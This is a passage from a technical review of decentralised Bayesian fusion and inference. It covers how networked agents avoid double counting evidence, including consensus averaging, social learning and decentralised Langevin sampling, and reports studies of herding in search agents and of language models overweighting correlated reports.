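| Split covariance intersection | 1.11 | 1.11 | ±2.07 | 95% |
| Send the new measurements separately | 1.00 | 1.00 | ±1.96 | 95% |

In the last row, each laboratory sends its old estimate and its new measurements as separate items. The receiver combines the old estimates by covariance intersection and adds the new measurements in full. Cros and colleagues list this as an option for networks that can send longer messages. In either approach, evidence counts as independent only once. After the exchange, B has A's new measurements, so in the next round both laboratories must treat them as possibly shared.

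Cros and colleagues also handle errors that all agents share for a known reason. If the pollutant level changes unpredictably from day to day, every laboratory's forecast misses the same change. In the simplest case, the agents fuse their estimates without this common error and then add its variance back. Another variant, inverse covariance intersection, assumes that all the estimates began from a common estimate and then took in independent evidence. *Inverse Covariance Intersection*, by Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck, presents it as less conservative than covariance intersection. *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion*, by Ajgl and Straka (2024), describes fusion with no knowledge of the overlap as mature and fusion with partial knowledge as an active research area.

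The agents can avoid bounds if they track which source each piece of evidence came from. With two agents this is easy, since A can subtract what it sent and recover B's own average of 56, just as it would remove a shared prior. In a larger network, A's data may also have reached B through C, so each message must label its evidence by source. Each laboratory could send a list of the average and count for every laboratory it has heard about, and the receiver would keep a single entry for each. The result is exact, however many routes the data take.

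These lists grow with the network, from four entries for four laboratories to a million for a million phones, and the entries would reveal each phone's contribution. Forsling and colleagues call keeping track of common information "cumbersome, or even impossible". Consensus averaging, which the next section explains, avoids the lists by controlling the total weight that each agent's data receive.

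Labels also don't show how strongly the errors of different sources are correlated. If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance, and each pair has correlation ρ, then *k* reports are worth *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the laboratories' errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they bought similar instruments, four laboratories would be worth 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand would be worth less than two.

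### Four agents searching a grid

*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) simulates repeated belief sharing in a team of four agents searching a 50-by-50 grid for one hidden target. Each agent sees the 25 cells around it and moves one cell at a time towards the cell it considers most likely. Episodes last up to 200 steps, in which one agent can see at most 40% of the grid. An episode succeeds if enough agents (two, three or four, depending on the condition) reach the target in time.

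Farr and colleagues compared four ways of communicating. Agents sent nothing, their single best guess at every step, their five most likely cells with the probabilities at every step, or the same five cells only when the *entropy* of their belief had changed by at least 0.2 since their previous message. Entropy describes how spread out a belief is and falls to zero when an agent is certain. Agents gave more weight to messages from more certain agents. The researchers based this weighting on covariance intersection, but that method's guarantee does not carry over to probabilities on grid cells.

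The researchers tested the four methods under every combination of three rates of message loss, three delays and three success criteria, running 1,000 episodes for each of the 108 conditions. They counted a failed episode as *malignant epistemic herding* if the agents' beliefs were nearly identical. Table cells with three numbers show results for episodes in which two, three and four agents had to reach the target, in that order.

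| What the agents sent | Success rate (%) | Average probability on the true cell | Herding, as % of failures | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.4 / 11.7 / 1.6 | 0.30 / 0.33 / 0.34 | – | 0 |
| Best guess, every step | 38.8 / 38.8 / 38.5 | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.36 | 96.3 / 96.9 / 96.6 | 1,856 / 1,891 / 1,947 |
| Five likeliest cells, every step | 63.9 / 62.8 / 61.1 | 0.63 / 0.65 / 0.65 | 99.0 / 98.7 / 98.9 | 1,537 / 1,622 / 1,715 |
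| Five likeliest cells, only after a change | 73.4 / 72.3 / 69.8 | 0.70 / 0.74 / 0.75 | 6.2 / 9.3 / 16.8 | 19 / 24 / 26 |

Sharing beliefs worked much better than sharing best guesses. Sharing beliefs only after a change worked better still, with over 98% fewer messages. Successful teams were slightly slower with this method, averaging about 94 steps when two agents had to arrive, compared with 86 under constant sharing.

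Farr and colleagues attribute the herding to a feedback loop. An agent that becomes confident in a wrong cell sends messages with a high weight. Its peers move towards the same belief and become more certain, and their messages then reinforce that belief. The simulated sensor never reported a target in a wrong cell, so the false confidence must have come from the messages.

The herding rates exaggerate the difference between the methods. Agents that share beliefs at every step nearly always hold the same belief, so almost any failure counts as herding. The success rates are better evidence of harm, and they differ by about 9 percentage points between constant and selective sharing. This gap depends on the size of the grid. When three agents had to arrive, the two methods did about equally well on a 25 by 25 grid (67.2% and 67.7%), but on a 100 by 100 grid constant sharing succeeded in 45.1%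 of episodes and selective sharing in 58.2%.

The researchers also varied the change in entropy that triggers a message, again with three agents required.

| Change needed to send a message | Success rate (%) | Herding, as % of failures | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (send at every step) | 62.9 | 100 | 1,605 |
| 0.05 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 51 |
| 0.10 | 65.3 | 26.5 | 32 |
| 0.20 | 69.5 | 8.9 | 23 |
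| 0.35 | 75.5 | 19.0 | 21 |

The smallest threshold cut messages by 97% and herding by over a third, but did not improve success. Success was highest at a threshold of 0.35, where herding was more common than at 0.20, so less herding did not always mean more targets found.

The simulation also assumed that all agents were identical, moved in lockstep, could reach each other directly and never sent false data, and that the single target never moved. Farr and colleagues did not test source tracking or a fusion rule with a proven guarantee, so the results do not show whether agents that fuse correctly would also herd. They also did not check whether the agents' stated probabilities matched how often the agents were right.

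### Language models that combine overlapping reports

Software agents built on language models often have to combine several texts from one source. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, compared language models' answers on this task with exact posteriors. In each of 2,976 test cases, a hidden fact is true or false. Two sources each issue three reports about it, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied the correlation between errors in reports from the same source, from 0 (independent reports) to 1 (three copies of the same report). They told the models all of this, including which reports came from which source, so Bayes' rule gives one correct probability for each case.

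Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two cases. GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior. Claude Haiku 5.5 double counted, as the weights in the next table show. A single independent report has a weight of 1. The errors are average squared differences between the stated and the correct probability.

| Correlation between one source's reports | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
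|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight of three matching reports | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Weight that Haiku gave them | 3.91 | 2.64 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Haiku's error | 0.0139 | 0.0185 | 0.0221 | 0.0312 |
| Haiku's error when told to count each source once | 0.0434 | 0.0251 | 0.0126 | 0.0010 |

Haiku gives three copies of a report almost as much weight as three independent reports. If both sources report "true" and the prior is 50%, the correct probability is 77.5%, but Haiku's weighting implies about 97%. Two older open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, give the copies even more weight, equivalent to 5.5 and 3.4 independent reports respectively.

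A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source once, which is a crude form of source tracking. This instruction nearly eliminated Haiku's error on copied reports but tripled its error on independent ones, because the model then ignored two thirds of the evidence. Opus and Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their error on independent reports rose from almost nothing to 0.044. Luna rarely followed it exactly, yet its error on independent reports fell by 0.014. Whether the instruction helps or hurts therefore depends on the model and on how much the reports overlap. A milder note that warned against both over-counting and under-counting did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it reduced Haiku's error on copied reports by only 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the instruction.

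The test was easier than real use because the models were given the exact reliability and correlation of the reports. In a smaller follow-up with 998 cases, Shao and colleagues described the correlation only in words and withheld the other numbers that determine it. Opus came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 319 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 for both when they had the full information. The study also tested only one round of combining reports, not the repeated exchanges that drive the laboratories' claimed variance towards zero.

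Shao and colleagues describe another kind of overlap that their test leaves out. Earlier research found that larger and more accurate language models make highly correlated errors, even when different companies built them. Agents that read separate documents can therefore still make the same mistakes, and labels on the documents would not reveal this overlap.

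## How can each agent approximate the posterior that all the data would give?

The *pooled posterior* is the distribution an agent would get by applying Bayes' rule to all the agents' data together. An agent can approximate it without receiving the other agents' data or counting any data twice, if it controls how much weight each agent's data get in the result.

With normal noise, each laboratory can summarise its data with two numbers. The first is the precision of its average, which is 1/4, and the second is that precision multiplied by the average, which is 13 for an average of 52. If the prior is diffuse, the precision of the pooled posterior is the sum of the laboratories' precisions, and its mean is the sum of their products divided by that total precision. Each laboratory therefore needs only these two sums over the network to compute the pooled posterior.

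### Consensus averaging

In *consensus averaging*, each agent repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers. Suppose laboratories A, B, C and D form a ring and have averages of 52, 56, 51 and 57. Each gives a weight of 1/3 to its own number and to each neighbour's. After one round, A holds (52 + 56 + 57)/3 = 55. The network's mean stays at 54 in every round because the three weights given to each laboratory's number add up to 1.

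The precisions are all 1/4, so their average is also 1/4. If A uses this average as the precision of its posterior, its 95% interval is ±3.92. After a few rounds, A's estimate is nearly the mean of all 100 measurements, which has a standard error of 1, so the interval contains the true level about 99.99% of the time. Multiplying the average by the number of agents gives the sum of the precisions, 1, and narrows the interval to ±1.96.

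| Rounds of averaging | A's estimate | True variance | Coverage of ±3.92 | Coverage of ±1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.00 | 4.00 | 95% | 67% |
| 1 | 55.00 | 1.33 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 2 | 53.78 | 1.04 | 99.99% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 54.11 | 1.00 | 99.99% | 95% |

An agent that applies the correction too early is overconfident, because it claims the precision of 100 measurements before their information has reached it. The agent also needs to know how many agents there are. If one laboratory drops out before the averaging starts and the others still multiply by four, they report ±1.96 from 75 measurements, an interval that contains the true value 91% of the time. The agents can count themselves with the same averaging procedure. One starts with 1 and the rest with 0, and each agent's value tends to 1 divided by the number of agents.

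The prior should also be counted only once. Suppose all four laboratories start from the informative prior with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2. If each includes the whole prior in its summary, multiplying by four counts the prior four times and gives 52.0 ± 1.39 instead of the correct 53.2 ± 1.75. Each laboratory should include a quarter of the prior's precision, so that the four shares add up to one prior.

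The speed of the averaging depends on the network. The weights form a matrix, and each round multiplies the disagreement by at most the second-largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. The difference between 1 and this factor is the *spectral gap*. In the ring of four, the factor is 1/3 and the gap is 2/3, so five rounds cut the disagreement at least a hundredfold. If the laboratories are connected in a row instead, the factor is about 0.80 and the same reduction can take 22 rounds. A ring of 100 agents may need about 3,500 rounds.

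### Learning a curve instead of a number

*Decentralized Online Ensembles of Gaussian Processes for Multi-Agent Systems* (Llorente, Waxman and Djurić, 2025) applies consensus averaging to Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over unknown curves. It approximates the curve by a weighted sum of fixed wave-like functions, so the agents only have to learn the weights. The precision is then a matrix and the mean is a vector, but the steps are the same as for the laboratories. At each time step, every agent summarises its new data, averages this summary with its neighbours' summaries for a set number of rounds, multiplies the result by the number of agents and adds it to its running total.

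Since the agents never return to old data, an error in one time step stays in the total. If the laboratories in the ring ran only one round per time step, A would give its own data and those of B and D 4/3 of their proper weight and would never learn from C. Its intervals would cover the truth 91% of the time, however long the process ran. Running more rounds per time step would reduce the error.

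Llorente and colleagues let each agent give equal weight to itself and to each neighbour, which leads to the true average only if all agents have the same number of neighbours. Otherwise, agents with more neighbours count for more. In a star of 100 agents, where one central agent is linked to all the others, the centre's data would get a third of the total weight. If all agents had equally precise data, the true variance would be 11.7 times the claimed one, and a "95%" interval would cover the truth 43% of the time. *Metropolis weights*, which Llorente and colleagues mention as an easy substitute, avoid this by setting the weight on each link according to whichever of its two agents has more neighbours, so both agents give each other the same weight.

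Llorente and colleagues tested five agents on three real data sets, with ten rounds of averaging per time step. The agents predicted about as accurately as a single agent with all the data. The researchers measured only the average squared error of the predictions, which depends on the posterior's mean and hardly at all on its width.

### Passing the posterior along a chain

Agents can avoid averaging by updating one after another. A sends its posterior, with a mean of 52 and a variance of 4, to B. B uses it as a prior and gets a mean of 54 with a variance of 2. C then gets 53 with a variance of 1.33, and D gets 54 with a variance of 1, which is the pooled posterior. D sends this back along the chain. Each data set is counted once, so the agents don't need to correct anything.

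Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026), in *Decentralized Machine Learning with Centralized Performance Guarantees via Gibbs Algorithms*, proved that this works for a much wider class of models. Their agents use a loss function in place of a likelihood. Each agent takes its predecessor's distribution and gives less probability to models with a higher average loss on its own data. A setting called the regularisation factor controls how strongly the loss counts. The final distribution is identical to the one that all the data would give, provided that each agent's factor is inversely proportional to its number of records. If all agents used the same factor, each record at a hospital with 10 patients would count 100 times as much as a record at a hospital with 1,000.

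The agents in the chain must follow a fixed order, and each must be available when its turn comes. They must also send whole distributions, which is easy for a normal distribution but not for a distribution over a neural network's millions of parameters. Bermudez and colleagues list distortion from limited communication as a practical challenge.

### Why a belief can find the truth and still be miscalibrated

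*Social learning* rules are for agents that choose between a few hypotheses while new data keep arriving. In 2012 Ali Jadbabaie and co-authors published an influential version that combines Bayes' rule with the older idea of averaging neighbours' opinions. Later researchers, including Angelia Nedić and co-authors, studied versions that average the logarithms of beliefs. In these versions, each agent applies a logarithmic pool whose weights sum to 1 in every round, then updates the pooled belief on its own new data.

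Lalitha, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Bayesian Learning over Graphs*, proved how fast this works for a finite set of hypotheses. Each agent's belief in a wrong hypothesis falls exponentially, at a rate of at least about

*v*₁*I*₁ + *v*₂*I*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*I*ₙ

for whichever wrong hypothesis makes this sum smallest. Here *I*ⱼ is the divergence for agent *j*, which is the average amount by which one round of its data raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth. The *centrality* *v*ⱼ is agent *j*'s long-run share of influence over the network, and the shares add up to 1. An agent whose own data cannot separate two hypotheses still learns which is true if another agent's data can.

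Suppose the laboratories want to know whether the level is 50 or 52, and each takes one new measurement per round. The divergence of one measurement is 2²/(2 × 10²) = 0.02. In the ring, every laboratory has a centrality of 1/4, so its log odds for the true level grow by 0.02 per round. With all the data in one place, they would grow by 0.08. After 100 rounds, a typical laboratory assigns the true level a probability of 88%, while the pooled data would give 99.97%.

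The laboratory's odds are roughly the fourth root of the pooled odds. The same factor of four made the interval too wide, and a laboratory can correct for it by raising its odds to the fourth power. Without this correction, its belief still goes to 100% in the long run, so it does find the truth. But when it is 88% sure, it would be right almost every time.

The correction is harder when agents have unequal influence. In one of Lalitha and colleagues' networks, a central agent weights itself and eight others equally, and each of the others splits its weight evenly between the centre and itself. The centre then has a centrality of 0.36 and each of the others has 0.08. If the agents raised their odds to the ninth power, they would count the centre's data 3.24 times and each other agent's 0.72 times. Under the rate formula, giving the centre more influence speeds up learning when the centre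 has the most informative data, so the weights that make a network learn fastest can move its beliefs further from the pooled posterior.

Oukaci and colleagues proved that the rate at which agents' beliefs converge on the truth cannot exceed a limit set by how informative their data are, whatever formula they use to pool beliefs. Below that limit, the rate depends on the formula. Two networks with the same data will therefore both eventually be certain of the truth, but they can hold different beliefs after 100 rounds, and then at most one of them has the pooled posterior.

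A convergence rate is also a poor guide to how often an agent chooses the wrong hypothesis. *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026) points out that the rate is a long-run average, which leaves out the random fluctuations in belief that cause wrong decisions. The paper therefore compares each agent's probability of error with that of an optimal centralised Bayesian system. Carpentiero and colleagues' result about delayed information applies here too, since even a laboratory that corrects its odds lacks its distant peers' latest measurements.

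### When agents learn their models from a few examples

The social-learning rule assumes that each agent knows how probable its data are under each hypothesis. Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, studied agents that have to learn this from examples. They describe an agent that may roll each of several labelled dice for a short time. The agent then gets an unlabelled die and has to work out which labelled die it matches.

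The obvious method is to compute the probability of the new rolls given the examples of each die, and divide by the total so that the beliefs add up to 1. This can fail when the agent has seen more examples of some dice than of others. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the agent has seen 6 heads in 10 throws of it and 580 heads in 1,000 throws of a second coin. After enough new throws of the first coin, the agent would give a probability of 80% to their having come from the second. This is because the second coin's rate of heads is close to 60% and the agent knows it precisely, while the 10 throws of the first coin are compatible with many other rates.

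Hare and colleagues instead judge each hypothesis separately. They take the probability of the new data given the agent's examples and divide it by the probability that an agent with no examples would assign. A ratio well above 1 favours the hypothesis, a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and a ratio near 1 means the agent has too few examples to tell. The next table shows the ratio their formula gives after unlimited new throws of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

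| Examples of the candidate coin | Final ratio |
|---|---|
| 6 heads in 10 throws | 2.8 |
| 60 heads in 100 throws | 8.2 |
| 5 heads in 10 throws | 2.2 |
| 50 heads in 100 throws | 1.04 |
| 500 heads in 1,000 throws | 0.00000003 |

With 10 examples of a fair coin, the agent has mild evidence for the wrong hypothesis. Only more examples would change that, no matter how many new throws the agent sees. The ordinary social-learning rule hides this limit on certainty because beliefs under it always go to 0 or 1.

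When the agents share their ratios over a network, each agent's value converges to the *m*th root of the product of all *m* agents' ratios. If four agents each have a ratio of 2.8 from their own examples, the product is about 61, which is strong evidence, but each agent still holds 2.8 however long they communicate. As before, an agent that knows there are four agents can raise its value to the fourth power to recover the product.

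### Neural networks

A neural network can have millions of parameters, and its exact posterior is far too complex to compute or send. Lalitha and colleagues adapted the social-learning rule to this case by making every agent describe its belief with a normal distribution that has one mean and one variance for each parameter. In each round, an agent goes through these steps:

1. It draws a batch of its own training data.
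2. It looks for the normal distribution closest to the posterior that Bayes' rule would give for this batch, with its current belief as the prior. It does so by minimising the sum of two quantities, the average error on the batch and the distance from the prior. This approximation is called *variational inference*.
3. It sends the resulting means and variances to its neighbours.
4. It combines the distributions it receives with its own, and the result becomes its prior for the next round.

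Step 4 is the same calculation as covariance intersection, with the network's averaging weights. Suppose two agents with equal weights hold beliefs about one parameter, one with mean 0.2 and variance 0.04 and the other with mean 0.6 and variance 0.01. The combined belief has mean 0.52 and variance 0.016.

Step 4 averages precisions, which makes the agents' variances too large by a factor of up to the number of agents, as with the uncorrected laboratories. Step 2 usually makes the agents too sure instead. A distribution with a separate variance for each parameter cannot represent dependence between parameters, and the closest such distribution is too narrow. If two parameters have a correlation of 0.9 in the true posterior, the approximation gives each of them only 19% of its true variance. The two errors may partly cancel, but nothing ensures that they do.

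The convergence proof assumes a finite set of possible parameters and exact updates, so it does not cover neural networks. Lalitha and colleagues therefore tested the method on images. Nine agents, connected in a star and holding different classes of images, reached an average accuracy of 97.55% on handwritten digits and 84.21% on pictures of clothing. A standard federated method with a server reached 98% on the digits and 87.33% on the clothing. When the links changed over time, accuracy on the digits was 96.5% with 25 agents and 92.3% with 100.

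Agents were more confident about classes in their own training data than about classes that only their peers had seen. When no agent had both 4s and 9s, which look alike, confidence stayed low on whichever of the two an agent had not trained on. A similarly difficult split of the clothing images reduced accuracy to 69.7%. Low confidence on hard classes is a good sign, but it does not show that the agents are well calibrated.

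### Sampling from the pooled posterior

An agent can also represent a posterior by a collection of samples, which does not require assuming that the posterior has a particular shape. *Langevin sampling* starts from any value and repeatedly takes a step towards higher posterior probability, then adds random noise. If the steps are small, the values it visits approximately follow the posterior.

In the decentralised version, agent *i* updates its value *x*ᵢ as follows:

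new *x*ᵢ = Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ − η × *g*ᵢ + √(2η) × noiseᵢ

The first term is a round of consensus averaging with weights *W*ᵢⱼ. In the second term, η is the step size and *g*ᵢ is the slope of the negative logarithm of agent *i*'s likelihood times its share of the prior. For laboratory A, whose average is 52, the slope is (*x* − 52)/4. Each agent draws fresh noise from a standard normal distribution. To save time, an agent can estimate the slope from a random subset of its data.

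Averaging this update over all *N* agents shows why the method works without any agent having to multiply by *N*. The consensus term leaves the network average unchanged. The agents' slopes add up to the slope of the pooled posterior, which is multiplied by η/*N*. Averaging *N* independent noise terms divides their variance by *N*, so the noise scale becomes √(2η/*N*). The network average therefore follows ordinary Langevin sampling for the pooled posterior with a step size of η/*N*, apart from a small error because each agent computes its slope at its own value.

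However, an individual agent does not hold the network average. Its own noise has the full variance of 2η, and its neighbours' values take several rounds of averaging to dilute it. Its slope also pulls it towards its own data at every step. One can calculate both effects exactly for the ring of laboratories, where the pooled posterior has a mean of 54 and a variance of 1.

| Step size η | Variance of the network average | Variance of A's samples | Mean of A's samples |
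|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 2.91 | 53.74 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 53.97 |
| 0.01 | 1.001 | 1.02 | 54.00 |

With a step size of 0.1, A's samples give an interval of ±2.13 instead of ±1.96. The error is larger for a poorly connected agent. If the laboratories were connected in a row, the variance at either end would be 1.30. Smaller steps reduce the error, but the samples then take longer to cover the posterior. An agent can also average once more before it records a sample, which in the ring removes eight ninths of the excess variance caused by disagreement. In this example the agents slightly overestimate their uncertainty, which is safer than underestimating it.

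### Changing networks and restricted values

The pull towards an agent's own data causes a bias that remains even when agents compute their slopes exactly. *DIGing-SGLD* (Bajwa, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2025) reduces this bias with *gradient tracking*. Each agent keeps a second quantity, which starts as its own slope. In every round, the agent averages this quantity with its neighbours' and adds the latest change in its own slope. The network average of the second quantity always equals the average of all the agents' slopes, so each agent's copy becomes an estimate of that average. The agent uses this estimate in place of its own slope when it updates its value. In the ring, this would bring the mean of A's samples to 54 with any step size small enough to keep the method stable. Gradient tracking would not remove the extra spread from A's own noise.

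Bajwa and colleagues also allowed the links between agents to change in every round, as long as the network is well enough connected over any fixed number of consecutive rounds. They proved an upper limit on the *Wasserstein distance* between each agent's distribution and the pooled posterior, which is the typical distance one would have to move samples of one distribution to turn them into samples of the other. For A with a step size of 0.1, this distance is about 0.09.

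The limit has three parts: the error that even a centralised sampler with finite steps would make, the difference between the network average and that sampler, and the distance between individual agents and the network average. The limit for the worst agent multiplies the third part by the square root of the number of agents, which is about 4.5 for 20 agents. For a fixed network, halving the target distance takes somewhat more than four times as many rounds, as it does under the best known limits for centralised sampling.

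The proof requires that each agent's part of the problem has a single, clearly curved peak, which excludes neural networks. Even the experiments met this condition only weakly. Bajwa and colleagues gave each of 20 agents 5 data points to fit a linear model with 6 parameters, so each agent's data left at least one combination of parameters undetermined, and only the agent's small share of the prior supplied any curvature there. As a result, the part of the theorem's error bound that depends on the starting point would shrink by less than a tenth over the experiment's 100 rounds. The results are therefore evidence of how the method performs in practice, with little support from the theorem.

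Across 200 runs of each method, the estimated distance between every agent's distribution and the exact posterior was modestly smaller with gradient tracking than with the simpler update, in two kinds of changing network. Gradient tracking also reached high accuracy sooner on a classification task with real medical data, in which each of 30 agents had a single patient record. The experiments used the step size that gave the best result after 100 rounds. A real network could not choose its step size by the distance to the posterior, because the exact posterior would be unknown. Each agent would also have only one run, so it would have to rely on successive samples, which resemble each other.

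Some quantities have limits that samples should respect. A pollutant level, for example, cannot be negative. Islam and Zhu (2026), in *Decentralized Proximal Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, added a force that pulls any sample outside the permitted region back towards it. A stronger force keeps the samples closer to the region but requires smaller steps. They proved that both the network average and, on average, the individual agents approach the restricted posterior. The number of rounds their guarantee requires grows with the 18th power of the accuracy, so halving the target distance could take over 260,000 times as many. This is a worst case, and their simulations needed only a few hundred rounds.

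Islam and Zhu compared four networks of agents: fully connected, a ring, a star and one with no links. Better-connected agents agreed sooner, and the network average was more stable than any single agent. In a test with two parameters, 20 agents had 500 observations each. The connected agents' samples gathered in the right part of the permitted region, while the unconnected agents' samples spread almost evenly over all of it. Islam and Zhu take this as evidence of how important communication is. But at the noise level in this test, 500 observations determine each parameter to within about 0.02, so an agent on its own should also have had a narrow posterior, and something other than a lack of data probably caused the spread.

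### What the experiments measured

None of these sampling and variational learning studies reports how often a single agent's 95% interval contains the true value. Lalitha and colleagues measured accuracy, prediction error and average confidence, and both sampling studies measured accuracy and Wasserstein distance.

Measuring an agent's distance from the posterior is no substitute for measuring coverage. Suppose the pooled posterior has a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 1, and an agent's distribution is 0.5 away from it. If the agent has the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, its 95% interval holds only 67% of the pooled posterior's probability. If it has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval holds 99.7%. If it has the right standard deviation but a mean of 54.5, the interval holds 92%. Bajwa and colleagues could have calculated such figures, since they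 estimated the mean and variance of each agent's distribution and knew the exact posterior.

*Beyond Gaussian Calibration* (2026) measures coverage for a single agent in simulations, but for frequentist intervals rather than posteriors. The agents learn a shared estimate by decentralised stochastic gradient descent, which is the update above without the added noise. Each run simulates the whole network and records where the agent's actual error falls within the distribution that the agent predicted for it. If the predictions are calibrated, 5% of the errors fall in the lowest 5% of the predicted distribution, and so on for every other percentage. By the paper's general bound, about 10,000 simulated networks are enough to estimate the calibration curve to within 2 percentage points at 99 levels at once, with 95% confidence.

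The same test would work for a Bayesian method. One would draw a true value from the prior, generate data for every agent, run the network and count how often each agent's credible interval contains the true value. This requires a simulation because real agents never learn a parameter's true value. They do learn whether their predictions come true, but this can be a weak check on the posterior. For example, a laboratory that forgets to multiply by four reports ±3.92 for the pollutant level when ±1.96 is correct. Its 95% interval for its next measurement is then ±19.99 instead of ±19.70 and covers 95.3% of measurements, so the laboratory would need well over 10,000 measurements to notice the difference.

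## How can an agent attach a confidence interval to an estimate learned over a network?

A confidence interval requires a standard error but no prior. The standard error is easy to calculate for the laboratories' averages, but harder for most learning networks, which fit a model with several parameters, usually by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD). At each step, an agent moves its parameters a little way down the slope of the loss (the measure of error) on a newly drawn record. The interval has to reflect how much the estimate would vary if the agents had drawn different records.

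### The normal distribution behind the interval

Suppose a server averages the agents' parameters after every step, and the final estimate is the average of the shared parameters over all *T* steps. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the error of this estimate is approximately normal for large *T*, with mean zero and covariance

*G*⁻¹ *S* *G*⁻¹ / *T*

*S* is the covariance of the noise in the agents' combined slope. *G* is the curvature of the network's loss at its minimum, meaning how fast the slope changes as the parameters move away. With one parameter, an error of *s* in the slope moves the apparent minimum by *s*/*G*, so the formula divides the noise variance by *G* twice. Statisticians call this the *sandwich variance* because *S* sits between two copies of *G*⁻¹.

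For the laboratories, the loss can be half the squared difference between the estimate and a measurement, which makes *G* equal to 1. One laboratory's slope has a noise variance of 100, so averaging the slopes from four laboratories gives *S* = 25. After 25 steps the variance of the estimate is 25/25 = 1, which gives a 95% interval of ±1.96.

The sandwich also corrects for a wrong belief about the noise. Suppose a laboratory working alone thinks its instrument has a standard deviation of 5 when the true value is 10, and so divides its squared error by 50, which makes *G* 1/25. A common shortcut takes 1/*G* = 25 as the variance of one measurement. After 25 measurements, this gives an interval of ±1.96, which contains the true level only 67% of the time. The noise in the slope actually has a variance of 100/25² = 0.16, so the sandwich gives a variance of 25 × 0.16 × 25 = 100 and the correct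 interval of ±3.92.

Averaging after every step takes a lot of communication. Li, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Estimation and Inference via Local SGD in Federated Learning*, proved that the normal limit still holds if the agents take several steps between rounds of averaging, provided the rounds don't grow too quickly. If round *m* has *E*ₘ steps and each agent takes *t* steps in total, the covariance becomes ν *G*⁻¹*SG*⁻¹/*t*, where

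ν = (average of *E*ₘ) × (average of 1/*E*ₘ)

The factor ν arises because the final estimate weights all rounds equally, although longer rounds use more data. If all rounds are the same length, ν is 1. If half the rounds have one step and half have nine, ν is 2.8 and the interval is 1.7 times as wide. Between rounds, agents with different data drift towards different answers, but the resulting error shrinks faster than the sampling error, so it does not appear in the limit.

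The interval is for the value that minimises the network's combined loss, so if the four bays differ, it is again an interval for their average level.

### Estimating the variance or cancelling it

The *plug-in* method estimates *G* and *S* directly. At each round, the agents send the slopes and second derivatives of their losses, and the server averages them and plugs the averages into the formula. This takes a lot of communication and computation for large models. With 1,000 parameters, each agent's matrix of second derivatives has a million entries, and the server has to invert a matrix of that size.

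*Self-normalisation*, which Li and colleagues call random scaling, needs only the path of the shared estimates. Let *ȳ*ₘ be the average of the first *m* shared estimates and *ȳ*_T the final average. If all rounds have the same length, the server computes for each parameter

*V* = (1/*T*³) × Σ *m*² (*ȳ*ₘ − *ȳ*_T)²

and reports *ȳ*_T ± 6.753√*V* as the 95% interval. If the noise doubles, both the error of *ȳ*_T and the typical size of √*V* double. The ratio between them therefore has a known distribution that does not depend on *G* or *S*. The multiplier is much larger than 1.96 partly because *V* is, on average, only about a sixth of the variance of *ȳ*_T, and partly because *V* is itself random.

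Li and colleagues tested both methods on a regression with five parameters and ten agents whose data differed. They ran each setting 1,000 times. Each cell shows the results after 5,000 and 40,000 steps per agent.

| When the agents average | Plug-in coverage (%) | Plug-in length | Self-normalised coverage (%) | Self-normalised length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 95.7 / 93.8 | 0.079 / 0.028 | 95.0 / 94.8 | 0.100 / 0.036 |
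| Every 5 steps | 93.7 / 93.1 | 0.097 / 0.034 | 97.7 / 96.9 | 0.144 / 0.049 |
| After rounds that grow as √*m* | 91.1 / 93.8 | 0.154 / 0.073 | 96.0 / 96.6 | 0.209 / 0.093 |

Plug-in intervals contained the true value slightly too rarely, especially early on. Self-normalised intervals contained it about 95% of the time or more, but were 27% to 48% longer than the plug-in intervals.

The interval lengths also show how much ν matters in practice. Averaging every five steps made the plug-in interval 24% longer than averaging at every step, although it should not widen the interval. This happened because the agents averaged at every step during a warm-up phase covering the first 5% of their observations. These short rounds made up 21% of all rounds, so ν was about 1.5 and its square root about 1.24. After 40,000 steps with growing rounds, more than half of the rounds belonged to the warm-up, and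 the interval was 2.6 times as long.

Self-normalisation is most useful when nobody can estimate the variance. Cai, Hu and Wu (2025), in *Federated Learning of Quantile Inference under Local Differential Privacy*, study agents that estimate a quantile, such as the median, without revealing their records. Each agent notes only whether its latest record is above the current estimate, and with probability 1 − *r* it replaces this answer with a coin flip. The variance depends on how densely the data lie around the quantile, which agents cannot learn from the noisy answers, and the loss has no usable second derivative. Cai and colleagues proved that the estimate still has a normal limit and built the interval from its successive values.

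Protecting privacy can make an agent's network estimate less precise than one it could compute alone. If the four laboratories estimated the median from 25 measurements each, the formula of Cai and colleagues would give a standard error of about 1.25 with truthful answers and about 2.5 if half the answers were coin flips. A laboratory that averaged its own 25 measurements would have a standard error of 2.

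### Networks without a server

Bonnerjee, Karmakar and Wu (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning*, studied agents that average with their neighbours on a graph once every τ steps. Gu and Chen proved in 2024 that the normal limit holds in this setting, and Bonnerjee and colleagues showed how quickly the estimate's distribution approaches it. They measured the gap between the two distributions by the largest error in the probability of any convex region, including any interval. If the gap is 0.05, a 95% interval based on the normal distribution covers the truth at least 90% of the time.

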